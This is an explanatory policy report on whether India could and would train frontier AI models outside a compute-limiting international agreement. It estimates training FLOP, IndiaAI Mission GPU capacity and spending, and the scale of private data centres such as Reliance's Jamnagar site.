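# Could and would India train frontier AI outside an international agreement?

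## What would it mean for India to train frontier AI outside an agreement?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train these models by running enormous calculations on specialised chips for months at a time. As of late 2026, no binding international agreement limits the size of those calculations. Several groups have drafted or called for one, mainly because they fear that AI systems much more capable than people could escape human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed draft, published in November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit.

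India is an obvious example of a state that might not accept such a limit. It has the world's largest population, a large software industry and a government programme, the IndiaAI Mission, that has paid for AI computing since 2024. It also built nuclear weapons without signing the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, a precedent that Scher and colleagues mention in a footnote to their draft. India would be outside an AI agreement if it refused to sign, signed but obtained exemptions, or joined and later withdrew. Its ability to train frontier models would then depend on chips, electricity, money and people, and its willingness would depend on politics, so the two questions need different kinds of evidence.

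### What a frontier training run takes

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a computer repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction, across trillions of words. Engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A frontier training run uses about as much computation as the largest runs in the world at the time, so no fixed number of FLOP defines it.

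The work runs on GPUs, chips that do many such operations at once. Analysts usually measure a mix of GPUs in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a 2022 design) that would have the same computing power. Training needs one tightly connected cluster, because each chip handles only a slice of the model or the text, and all the chips must combine their results before the next step can start. A slow link leaves thousands of them idle. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, depends much less on these connections, because one group of chips can answer one user without waiting for the rest. So a country can own many GPUs but have no cluster that can train a frontier model.

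The largest operating site is Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that in August 2026 the site held the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, had 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and had cost about $35.8 billion (*Colossus 2* profile). To power it quickly, SpaceXAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. At the same ratios, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need roughly 85 megawatts and $3.2 billion. Actual H100s would need more electricity, since Colossus 2 uses newer and more efficient chips.

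The remaining input is skilled people, and they are scarce. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can advance frontier AI. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on two large models, describes the kind of work they do. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own low-level chip code, overlapped calculation with communication so that fewer chips sat idle, and redesigned part of the model because an earlier design often became numerically unstable as they enlarged it. A team without that experience could get much less out of the same chips.

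### Two ways to estimate the size of a run

Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate a run from it:

compute = chips × seconds × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, would perform about 3×10^26 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that remains after losses to waiting, breakdowns and restarts.

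Each factor is an assumption, and chip speed is easy to misjudge because it depends on numerical precision. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers, so the same fleet would perform 6×10^26 FLOP over the same 90 days if the developer trained in 8-bit. Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent by its 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the 8-bit speed. Two reasonable estimates of the same run can differ by a factor of two for this reason alone. Utilisation matters less. Scher and colleagues use 50 per cent in their example and call their parameters realistic but optimistic.

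If the developer has published the model's dimensions, a different formula works without any knowledge of the hardware:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. For each token in training, every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the forward pass. The correction that follows takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, so only the active ones count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion of them, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports 33 trillion tokens of training text. Six times 49 billion times 33 trillion is about 10^25 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would overstate the total by a factor of more than thirty.

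The second formula covers only pre-training, the long first phase on raw text. DeepSeek then trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, and merged their abilities into one model. The formula leaves out that work and all the earlier failed experiments, so 10^25 is a lower bound on the compute used to develop DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The hardware formula estimates how much compute a site could supply if its owner devoted all of it to one run, so it is the one to use for a data centre that has not yet trained anything.

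Published estimates of the largest training runs only cover models released through 2025. Epoch AI puts Grok-3, which SpaceXAI released in February 2025, at 4.6×10^26 FLOP with high confidence, and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released that May, at 1.5×10^26 with a confidence rating of "speculative". In September 2026, the largest run in Epoch AI's data was still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5×10^26. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published figures for their closed models of 2026. Outsiders can try to infer compute from test scores, but when Epoch AI checked that method on models of known size, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The growth trend is a better guide. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and a year of such growth after Grok 4 would put the largest run of mid-2026 near 2.5×10^27 FLOP, though nobody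 outside the companies can confirm that number.

### What an agreement might contain

The MIRI draft is a treaty text with articles, definitions and commentary, centered on limits on total training FLOP. Members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) and any further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission.

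Limits on training FLOP are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, so members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Scher and colleagues based this threshold on how long training would take. Sixteen H100s at 8-bit precision and half utilisation reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10^24, so a hobbyist could accidentally enter the monitored range but would struggle to reach the prohibited one. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many.

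The drafters set the ban at 10^24 FLOP, below the size of models that already existed. They describe DeepSeek-V3, at 3×10^24 FLOP, as near the best of August 2025, and count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by the middle of that year. They set the limit this low because nobody knows at what size a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. For the same reason, they would also restrict AI research and let the treaty's technical body lower the limits. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already drafted a shorter treaty with the same ban above 10^24 FLOP and with regulation starting from 10^21.

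Under the MIRI draft, non-members could not own or operate AI chips without supervision if the chips might lead to superintelligence, and members would refuse to sell them such chips or the machines that make them. If a non-member continued anyway, members could move from diplomacy and sanctions to what the draft calls disrupting its AI development. Any unauthorised training above the draft's limits would also be presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. This would apply to an Indian training run of 2×10^24 FLOP even if the model's only purpose were to translate between Indian languages. Only members could apply for an exemption for such a model.

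All of this is a proposal by researchers that no government has adopted. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not yet exist and that their numbers are guesses. They do expect that an agreement led by the United States and China would attract nearly all other states.

The text that governments have signed is much milder. On 21 September 2026 the office of the Finnish president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), whose 22 first signatories were leaders and ministers from countries including Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa. The leaders of the United States, China and India were not among them. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution"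 that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The text contains no FLOP limit, so a state could endorse all of it and still train models of any size.

### The frontier bar and the treaty bar

The question of whether India could train frontier AI outside an agreement therefore covers two tests of very different difficulty. The first is matching the world's best models (the frontier bar), and the second is exceeding the limit in a treaty (the treaty bar), which is 10^24 FLOP in both the MIRI and Miotti drafts. The hardware formula converts each bar into a number of chips. The table assumes a 90-day run at 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40 per cent utilisation; training in 8-bit would halve every figure in the last column.

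| Training compute | What it corresponds to | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI draft's limit on further training of an existing model | about 32 |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft's ban on new training runs | about 320 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 3,200 |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate | about 160,000 |
| 2.5×10^27 FLOP | Largest run of mid-2026, if the fivefold yearly growth held | about 800,000 |

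Grok 4 took roughly 500 times as much computation as the treaty allows. At the 2025 H100 price that Scher and colleagues give, the 320 chips for a 10^24 FLOP run cost about $10 million, which a large university or a mid-sized company could afford. The 160,000 chips for a run the size of Grok 4 would cost about $5 billion at the same price.

The computing power needed to match the frontier keeps rising, while a treaty's threshold would stay where negotiators set it or fall as algorithms improved. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a country that aims to match today's largest training run will be behind the frontier by the time it does.

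Matching the best models may take less compute than the largest training runs use. By DeepSeek's own assessment, V4-Pro, which was pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP, trailed the leading closed models by three to six months in reasoning tests. Its rivals have since released newer models, and DeepSeek had years of practice. Still, this is the best public evidence that a skilled team can come close with a small fraction of the compute of the largest known training run. It suggests that reaching the frontier takes between several thousand and several hundred thousand chips, depending on the team's skill and how closely its model must match the best ones.

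An agreement would change what counts as the frontier. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is unremarkable today. But if the members of an agreement kept to a ban starting at that size, an Indian run of 10^25 FLOP on some 3,200 H100s would be the largest new training run anywhere. India would not take the lead at once, because the MIRI draft lets members keep using the larger models they already have, but it might after several years if no one else advanced.

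### Three ways India could matter

The most direct way is for an Indian company or government laboratory to train its own model. It would then need every input in India, including the experienced team. How hard that is depends on whether the frontier bar or the treaty bar applies.

India could also host another developer's training run. The developers of leading models often do not own the computers they use; Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic work almost entirely on chips that belong to their cloud partners. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at the two Colossus sites, and either side may end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX stock-market filing quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). A similar arrangement in India would require land, power, chips and permission, but hardly any Indian AI researchers.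 An American company that trained there would probably still answer to American law, which the United States would have strong reason to apply if it were a member of the treaty. Hosting would weaken the treaty more if the developer's home state had also stayed out, or if the developer moved its whole business to India to escape the limits.

The last way is export. Chips that reach India could go on to buyers the members wanted to cut off. Models spread far more easily, since a developer that publishes a model's parameters, as DeepSeek does, cannot recall the copies. Scher and colleagues concede that members could not stop people from using models already released, so they propose limiting further training to 10^23 FLOP instead. A group in a non-member state could pass that limit in three months with 32 H100s and a downloaded model, and then publish the result. Skills are even harder to track.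 The MIRI draft would bar researchers in member states from work that advances general AI, and some of them might choose to continue it in a country that had not signed.

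## How much computing power does the IndiaAI Mission provide?

By June 2026 private companies had committed more than 45,000 GPUs to the IndiaAI Mission, according to the Indian business newspaper Financial Express. That is about 140 times the 320 H100s needed for a 90-day training run at the MIRI draft's limit, but little more than a quarter of the 160,000 needed for a run the size of Grok 4's. India could not use all 45,000 to train one model, however, because they belong to 15 companies, some may not be installed yet, and the government pays for hours of use instead of owning them.

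### How the government buys GPU time

The Cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (103.7 billion rupees, or about $1.1 billion at 93 rupees to the dollar). PMIndia's official announcement, *Public AI Compute Infrastructure of 10,000 or more GPUs to be Established*, set a target of at least 10,000 GPUs.

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which runs the Mission, chose to have cloud companies rent out those GPUs rather than buy them itself. In August 2024 it invited companies to apply for a place on an approved list. Nineteen applied and ten passed the technical check, according to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), a written reply to parliament. The ten offered 18,693 GPUs, of which 14,461 were already installed in their data centres. MeitY has kept the list open so companies can add newer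 chips in later rounds.

Each company quotes an hourly price for every type of chip and length of lease. The lowest quote is called the L1 price, and other companies must match it if they want to supply the same chip. *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), from the government's Press Information Bureau, lists the L1 prices from the second round. An hour of on-demand use cost ₹153 on one H100, ₹323 on Nvidia's newer B200 and ₹45 on an L4, a small chip meant mainly for inference. Longer leases were cheaper. An AMD MI325X cost ₹169 an hour on demand and ₹85.50 an hour on a twelve-month lease.

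Approved companies then install the chips and connect them to the IndiaAI Compute Portal, which opened in March 2025. Start-ups, researchers, small businesses and government bodies apply there for computing time. *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes the rules. Researchers need an h-index (a measure of how often others cite their papers) of at least 5, or equivalent citations. The portal automatically approves requests below 5,000 GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) each month, and a government committee reviews anything larger.

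The government normally pays up to 40 per cent of the GPU bill and the user pays the rest. Officials often quote a price of ₹65 an hour, about 70 US cents, but siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push* shows that this is an average over all chip types. Chips suited to training cost more. MeitY put the average price of high-end GPUs at ₹150 an hour before the subsidy, or ₹90 after the full 40 per cent subsidy.

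Companies that train large models from scratch seem to get better terms, though the reports conflict. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* relays a claim that the government covers their whole computing bill, but it also puts the subsidy for Sarvam AI, the Bengaluru start-up with the largest allocation, at ₹98.68 crore of a ₹246.71 crore project, or 40 per cent. The government may provide some of the rest in exchange for shares. Mint's *Centre leads Soket AI’s $27 million seed round amid sovereign AI push* reported in December 2026 that the Mission was putting about ₹195 crore, convertible into equity, into Soket AI, another of the chosen developers.

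This arrangement let the Mission pass its 10,000-GPU target within a year without paying for any data centres. But each provider decides where to put its chips and how to connect them, and the government cannot combine them for its own project.

### Why the GPU counts disagree

Officials and newspapers have published very different totals, mostly because they count different things.

| Date | GPUs | What the number counts |
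|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 10,000 | Target |
| February 2025 | 18,693 | Offered by the first ten companies |
| May 2025 | 34,333 | Approved after two rounds |
| June 2025 | about 17,300 | Installed |
| February 2026 | 15,114 | In use |
| March 2026 | 38,231 | Onboarded |
| June 2026 | over 45,000 | Onboarded |

An onboarded GPU is one that a provider has committed to the portal, and it may still be on order. In mid-2025, Outlook Business counted about 17,300 installed GPUs out of 34,333 approved. Yotta Data Services, the largest provider, had installed about half of its share and was waiting for the rest, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*. Jio Platforms was still buying its chips. Providers had six months from their letters of intent to finish, so the installed share should have risen since, but the later official totals count onboarded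 GPUs, not installed ones.

Much of the remaining confusion comes from promised GPUs. In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau gave the total as 38,000 GPUs. On 17 February 2026, during an AI summit in Delhi, the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised another 20,000 "in the coming weeks", and the Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Moment* (2026) soon described an expansion to more than 58,000. Five weeks later his deputy, Jitin Prasada, gave the total as 38,231 in *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026), so almost none of the new GPUs had arrived. About a third of them had arrived by June. In mid-October a government web page, Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, still gave the total as "more than 38 thousand".

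The press has also reported a total of 62,000 GPUs. That figure adds 24,000 new GPUs to the earlier 38,000, so it probably mixes onboarded chips with ones that companies had only offered. The larger targets probably do too. The Mission's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, said early in 2026 that installed capacity could reach 100,000 by the end of the year, and the government reportedly aims to reach 200,000 in the longer term by building with private companies. The June figure of just over 45,000 is the best one to use, as an upper limit on what was installed at that time.

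The totals also count a small inference chip and a top training chip as one GPU each. About three-quarters of the first round's GPUs were strong training chips (12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s), according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The second round's price list is much more mixed, with L4s and several Intel and Amazon chips alongside the B200s. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, that a major portion of the available GPUs suit inference better than frontier training. His description is hard to reconcile with the first round's chips but could be true of those added later.

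### What the approved hours amount to

By August 2026 the government had approved 9.318 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, as Prasada told parliament and the news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Suppose that every one of these hours was on an H100, at 10^15 FLOP per second and 40 per cent utilisation:

9.318 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.3×10^25 FLOP

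Training Grok 4 took about 37 times as much computing power as all the approved GPU-hours could provide. Those hours went to many separate users, and the average project received about 39,000 GPU-hours, enough for 5.7×10^22 FLOP. Running continuously, all 45,000 GPUs could supply the hours approved for all 237 projects in nine days.

The 9.3 million GPU-hours for the 237 projects probably leave out the largest users. Sarvam received 4,096 H100s from Yotta. At the L1 price for a monthly lease, ₹134 an hour, the ₹246.71 crore for its project would buy about 18 million GPU-hours, or roughly six months on all 4,096 chips. That is twice the total for the 237 projects, so the government must count the companies it selected to build models separately, unless most of Sarvam's money went on something other than GPU time. Six months on 4,096 H100s would produce about 2.6×10^25 FLOP, a twentieth of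 the compute used to train Grok 4.

These amounts are tiny compared with frontier computing power but large compared with the limits in the draft treaties. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, which at around ₹140 an hour costs ₹9.7 crore, or about $1 million, before any subsidy. Sarvam's 4,096 chips could do it in a week, and in about 70 days they could match the 10^25 FLOP that DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. Soket AI may already have passed 10^24 FLOP. With the Mission's support, it trained EKA-1, a model with 26 billion parameters, on 7.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 1.2×10^24 FLOP if all the parameters are active.

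If India joined an agreement, the government could use the Mission's approval rules to refuse training runs near the size that the MIRI draft bans, at least on the Mission's GPUs, without a new inspection system. The portal automatically approves requests for up to 5,000 GPU-hours, which allows about 7×10^21 FLOP on H100s or about 1.6×10^22 on B200s. The draft starts to require permission between the two, at 10^22 FLOP. Anyone planning a run near the ban would have to ask the committee first, unless they split the work into many small requests.

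### Why 45,000 GPUs are not a cluster

If all 45,000 GPUs were H100s in a single cluster, they could perform about 1.4×10^26 FLOP in 90 days. That would be 28 per cent of Grok 4's training compute, and close to Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4. The real mix of chips could raise or lower the figure, but not by enough to reach Grok 4. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Even if every GPU other than the first round's 12,896 H100s were a B200, the pool would equal about 85,000 H100s, little more than half the number needed to match Grok 4's training compute in 90 days.

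The IndiaAI Mission's GPUs are spread across fifteen companies' data centres rather than gathered in one cluster, and the ordinary links between those sites are far too slow for a training run that spans them. The chips also come from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, which use different software and different connections between chips. Even one provider's share can be hard to use as a unit. Jio's, for example, was to consist of 752 Nvidia H200s and 268 AMD MI300Xs.

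The lease terms add to the problem. Abhijeet Kate, co-founder of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions, told Singh that a seven-day limit on leases creates "real operational risk" for companies adapting existing models. A large training run lasts months, but the selected model developers evidently get longer leases, since Sarvam's budget covers about half a year.

Sarvam's 4,096 H100s are the largest block the Mission is known to have given one user, and because they all came from Yotta, they are also the most likely to form a single cluster. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take them almost ten years. The government could help create a larger cluster by paying one provider to install tens of thousands of identical chips at one site. NE Herald's *Yotta's Mega AI Power Play* reports that Yotta has announced a private cluster of 20,736 newer Nvidia GPUs, so Indian companies are at least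 planning clusters of that size.

The latest tender could bring the government closer, because it changes what the state buys. According to Business Standard, the Mission plans to add 10,000 GPUs, buy five years of their time in advance, and allocate it to users as they apply. If one company housed all 10,000 and they were H100s, they could perform 3.1×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, three times the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But the Tamil newspaper Dinamalar reported that the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, the state research body that runs the tender, relaxed the rules in early November so that companies with fewer GPUs could bid. More bidders may lower the price, but they also make it less likely that the GPUs will be at one large site.

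### The Delhi system

The government has ordered one large machine for itself. Prasada told parliament in August 2026 that the government had issued a purchase order for a system of about 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1×10^18 FLOP per second, at a government data centre in Shastri Park, Delhi. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would perform about 3.4×10^24 FLOP in 90 days. That is less than one per cent of the computation used to train Grok 4, but more than three times the MIRI draft's limit for new training runs.

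The true figure may be lower, because the rating could be for less precise arithmetic. MeitY rates an earlier state system, AIRAWAT, at 200 "AI petaflops" from 320 Nvidia A100s. That is 625 trillion operations per second per chip, twice what an A100 can do in ordinary 16-bit training. If MeitY rated the Delhi system the same way, the system would match about 550 H100s and perform 1.7×10^24 FLOP in 90 days. It could still pass the treaty limit in less than two months.

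If India stayed outside an agreement, this machine would matter more than its small size suggests, because the government could run it without persuading a provider to give up paying customers, and no company could rent it to someone else.

### What the government has spent

The Mission allocates ₹4,563.36 crore (about $490 million) to computing over five years, 44 per cent of its total budget. If the government spent all of it renting H100s at ₹140 an hour, it would get about 326 million GPU-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is 4.7×10^26 FLOP, enough for roughly one training run the size of Grok 4, with nothing left for other users. Anthropic's contract for the Colossus sites costs more each month than the Mission's entire five-year budget.

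The Mission has spent far less than planned. Financial Express, citing MeitY's budget documents, reports that the whole Mission spent only ₹19.25 crore in the year to March 2025. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the following year, later cut to ₹800 crore, and allocated ₹1,000 crore for the year to March 2027. Even if the Mission spends all of the ₹800 crore and the ₹1,000 crore, it will have used about 18 per cent of its budget after three of its five years.

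This is partly because the Mission pays only for the hours people use, and they have not used many. Under the new tender, payment would no longer depend on use. Ten thousand GPUs for five years is 438 million GPU-hours, which would cost about ₹6,100 crore at ₹140 an hour, more than the whole computing budget. A five-year lease should be much cheaper per hour, but even at half that rate the GPUs would take two-thirds of the budget. The money is budgeted, but the government would have to release it much faster than it has so far.

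### Idle chips and foreign customers

In February 2026 the Takshashila Institution found that 15,114 of the roughly 40,000 GPUs on the portal were in use, and that the portal had just over 300 users. Sarvam and three other model developers could account for most of the GPUs in use, since Outlook Business reported that the other three expected allocations similar in size to Sarvam's. Financial Express quotes a higher estimate of unused capacity, at nearly 80 per cent of the GPUs. Some of the unused GPUs may not be installed, so none of these figures shows how many working chips are free. Still, *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in October 2026, also describes India's domestic computing capacity as severely underused despite the subsidised rates.

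The Takshashila Institution suspects that the application process keeps users away. Rhodium Group puts more weight on weak demand, since few Indian start-ups train their own models and the big IT companies prefer global cloud services. Both explanations are plausible, but the Mission's rules have probably made demand look weaker than it is. Kate estimates that more than 60 per cent of the start-ups asking for GPUs want them for inference, but S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said in November 2026 that the Mission had so far supported only training.

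Providers have to pay for their GPUs whether or not anyone uses them, so they asked for permission to sell elsewhere. In October 2026 unnamed officials told Business Standard that the government had accepted the request and was likely to encourage providers to sell computing time at commercial rates to customers worldwide. One official said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Foreign customers would not get the L1 prices, because the government subsidises those prices.

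This would open a small version of the hosting route to foreign developers. Rhodium Group expects Chinese developers short of chips to want to rent spare Indian capacity for as long as American export rules leave gaps around remote access. A block of 4,096 H100s is too small to match the largest training runs. But if an agreement banned runs above 10^24 FLOP in member states and India had not joined, a foreign developer could rent that block, finish a banned run in a week and take the model home. Indian officials are considering foreign sales as a way to keep providers profitable, and nothing suggests that they have thought about a treaty. They could withdraw the permission later, although by then providers might depend on the income.

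### AI Mission 2.0

In January 2026 Vaishnaw said that a second phase of the programme would begin within five to six months with more money, but he gave no budget, according to The New Indian Express' *Govt preparing to launch AI Mission 2.0 after $70 bn investment*. The $70 billion in the headline refers to investment in computing infrastructure, many times what the Mission itself could have spent. In February he said the new phase would focus on research and innovation, according to Bizz Buzz's *AI Mission 2.0 to launch soon; IndiaAI to add 20,000 GPUs* (2026).

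The five to six months ended in the summer, but as of early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Cabinet had approved AI Mission 2.0 or given it a budget. Work on it continued, though. Krishnan said in late November that more than 200 companies had registered or were preparing applications for the Mission's next phase, according to NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI*. He also said that the government was working out how to subsidise inference. Subsidised inference would put more of the idle GPUs to work running existing models, leaving fewer free for training.

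## Could the private data centres being built in India hold a frontier training run?

As of early December 2026, no private data centre in India was known to be able to hold a frontier training run. The closest is the one Reliance Industries is building for Nvidia's GB300 chips at Jamnagar, in Gujarat. Its planned first phase of 120 megawatts (MW) could match Grok 4's training run in about three and a half months, but Reliance is behind schedule. Most of the other large projects are for American companies, which would decide what to train there.

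### Two years of promises at Jamnagar

Reliance, India's largest private company, refines oil, runs shops and owns Jio, a mobile network with more than 500 million customers. Its chairman, Mukesh Ambani, first promised "gigawatt-scale" AI data centres at Jamnagar at the 2024 shareholders' meeting. Data Center Dynamics reported that he gave no timetable and described the aim as the world's lowest cost of inference. Press reports in early 2025 put the plan at 3 gigawatts (GW). After Reliance's quarterly results in October 2025, Outlook Money described a gigawatt-scale centre as already under way with Google Cloud.

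At the Delhi AI summit in February 2026, Ambani promised that Reliance and Jio would invest ₹10 lakh crore (₹10 trillion, or about $108 billion) over seven years, and that more than 120 MW would start up at Jamnagar in the second half of 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *Jio Intelligence to Invest Rs 10 Lakh Crore to Build Multi-Gigawatt AI-Ready* (2026). This time he named training as well as inference as a purpose.

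The ₹10 lakh crore ($108 billion) that Ambani has promised would be enough for a very large site. At Colossus 2's cost per megawatt, it would buy a little under 3 GW, including chips, although his plan also has to pay for a national network of small inference sites. Over seven years, the promise comes to about ₹1.43 lakh crore a year. The entire Reliance group, including its refineries and shops, invested ₹1.44 lakh crore in the year to March 2026, according to Reliance Industries' *49th AGM Transcript* (2026). The group would have to roughly double its investment to keep the promise without cutting anything else. Its chief financial officer, V. Srikanth, said in October 2026 that capital spending had stayed almost flat.

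At the June 2026 meeting, Reliance told shareholders that it would commission the first 120 MW by the end of the year. But on 30 October, Srikanth told an analyst that the company was still finishing 44 MW, which would take another four to six months, and was thinking about "another 120-megawatt", which would "take some time" (Reliance Industries, *Webcast & Transcript*, 2026).

He did not say where the 44 MW was, but the size fits Jamnagar. In June Reliance said that its initial fleet there was equivalent to more than 75,000 H100s and that the full 120 MW would hold more than 200,000. At that ratio, the initial fleet would need about 45 MW. If the 44 MW is that fleet, its first chips will start running between the end of February and the end of April 2027, and the full 120 MW will follow at a date Reliance has not given. As of early December there was no public sign that any of it was running.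 The 44 MW close to completion is about 4 per cent of the gigawatt Ambani promised more than two years ago.

### How large a run Jamnagar could do

Reliance says its fleet equals those numbers of H100s "on an AI-inference basis", but it has not published the number of GB300s or explained the conversion. Comparing chips on inference favours newer ones. A GB300 is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, which is often precise enough to run a finished model but which few developers yet trust for training. It also has far more memory than an H100, which lets it serve more users at once but helps less in training.

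The site's electricity gives an independent check on Reliance's claim of 200,000 H100-equivalents from 120 MW, which implies almost 1,670 per megawatt. Colossus 2, which uses the same generation of chips, gets about 1,160 per megawatt by Epoch AI's count in 8-bit speed, a reasonable measure for training. At that ratio, 120 MW would power about 140,000 H100-equivalents for training, or 70 per cent of what Reliance claims, and the 44 MW would power about 51,000.

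The table uses these estimates for a 90-day run at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Site | H100-equivalents for training | 90-day run in 16-bit | 90-day run in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance, 44 MW | 51,000 | 1.6×10^26 FLOP | 3.2×10^26 FLOP |
| Reliance, 120 MW | 140,000 | 4.3×10^26 FLOP | 8.7×10^26 FLOP |
| Colossus 2, 946 MW | 1.1 million | 3.4×10^27 FLOP | 6.8×10^27 FLOP |

These are upper estimates. If the 120 MW also has to run the cooling and the rest of the building, the chips might get only 75 to 90 per cent of it, enough for 105,000 to 125,000 H100-equivalents. Reliance has also not said whether the links between chips will be fast enough to train one model on the whole fleet. A company that wanted the chips only for inference could save money by linking them in smaller groups. It could add faster links later, probably for much less than the chips cost, but the work would take months.

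Even so, Jamnagar would change India's position. The 44 MW alone would have about as much training compute as all 45,000 of the IndiaAI Mission's GPUs if every one of them were an H100, and a single company would control it. It could repeat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training in about six days and exceed the MIRI draft's limit in about 14 hours. In 90 days it could complete a run close in size to Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4. The full 120 MW could match Grok 4's training compute in 104 days of 16-bit training, or 52 days of 8-bit.

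The 120 MW is 13 per cent of the power of Colossus 2, one of the largest sites, and the 44 MW is less than 5 per cent. Both will also arrive late. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run of spring 2027 will use more than 8×10^27 FLOP, about fifty times what the 44 MW could do in 90 days. A company could repeat the largest run of 2025 at Jamnagar, but to match the largest run of 2027 it would need a site about the size of Colossus 2.

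### The other large projects

Several other announced projects are bigger than Jamnagar's first phase, and none of the bigger ones has a date before 2028.

| Site and builder | Who would use it | Planned size | Chips | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamnagar, Reliance | Reliance | 44 MW, then 120 MW | Nvidia GB300 | First part due by about April 2027 |
| Jamnagar, Reliance | Meta | 168 MW, with an option to expand | Supplied by the tenant | Due by June 2028 |
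| Visakhapatnam, Google and Adani | Google | About 1 GW | Not announced | Unveiled October 2025 |
| Andhra Pradesh, Reliance | Reliance | 1 GW | Not announced | Memorandum, November 2025 |
| Navi Mumbai, AdaniConneX | CoreWeave | 240 MW, with an option for 480 MW | Nvidia Vera Rubin | First buildings due mid-2028 |
| Tata | OpenAI | 100 MW, perhaps 1 GW later | Not announced | Reported as under construction |
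| Chennai, Larsen & Toubro | Companies that rent GPUs | 250 MW first phase | 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, including B300s | Installing chips |
| Anakapalli, ReNew | Not named | 1 GW | Not announced | Unveiled November 2026 |

The best documented centre is the one for Meta, the owner of Facebook. Reliance will design, build, power and operate it, and Meta will lease it, according to Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026). The two companies signed in June 2026 and allowed two years for delivery. Srikanth said in October that Reliance was building a centre for a hyperscaler (a company that runs computing at very large scale) and that the customer was paying for the GPUs. He did not name the customer, but the description fits Meta.

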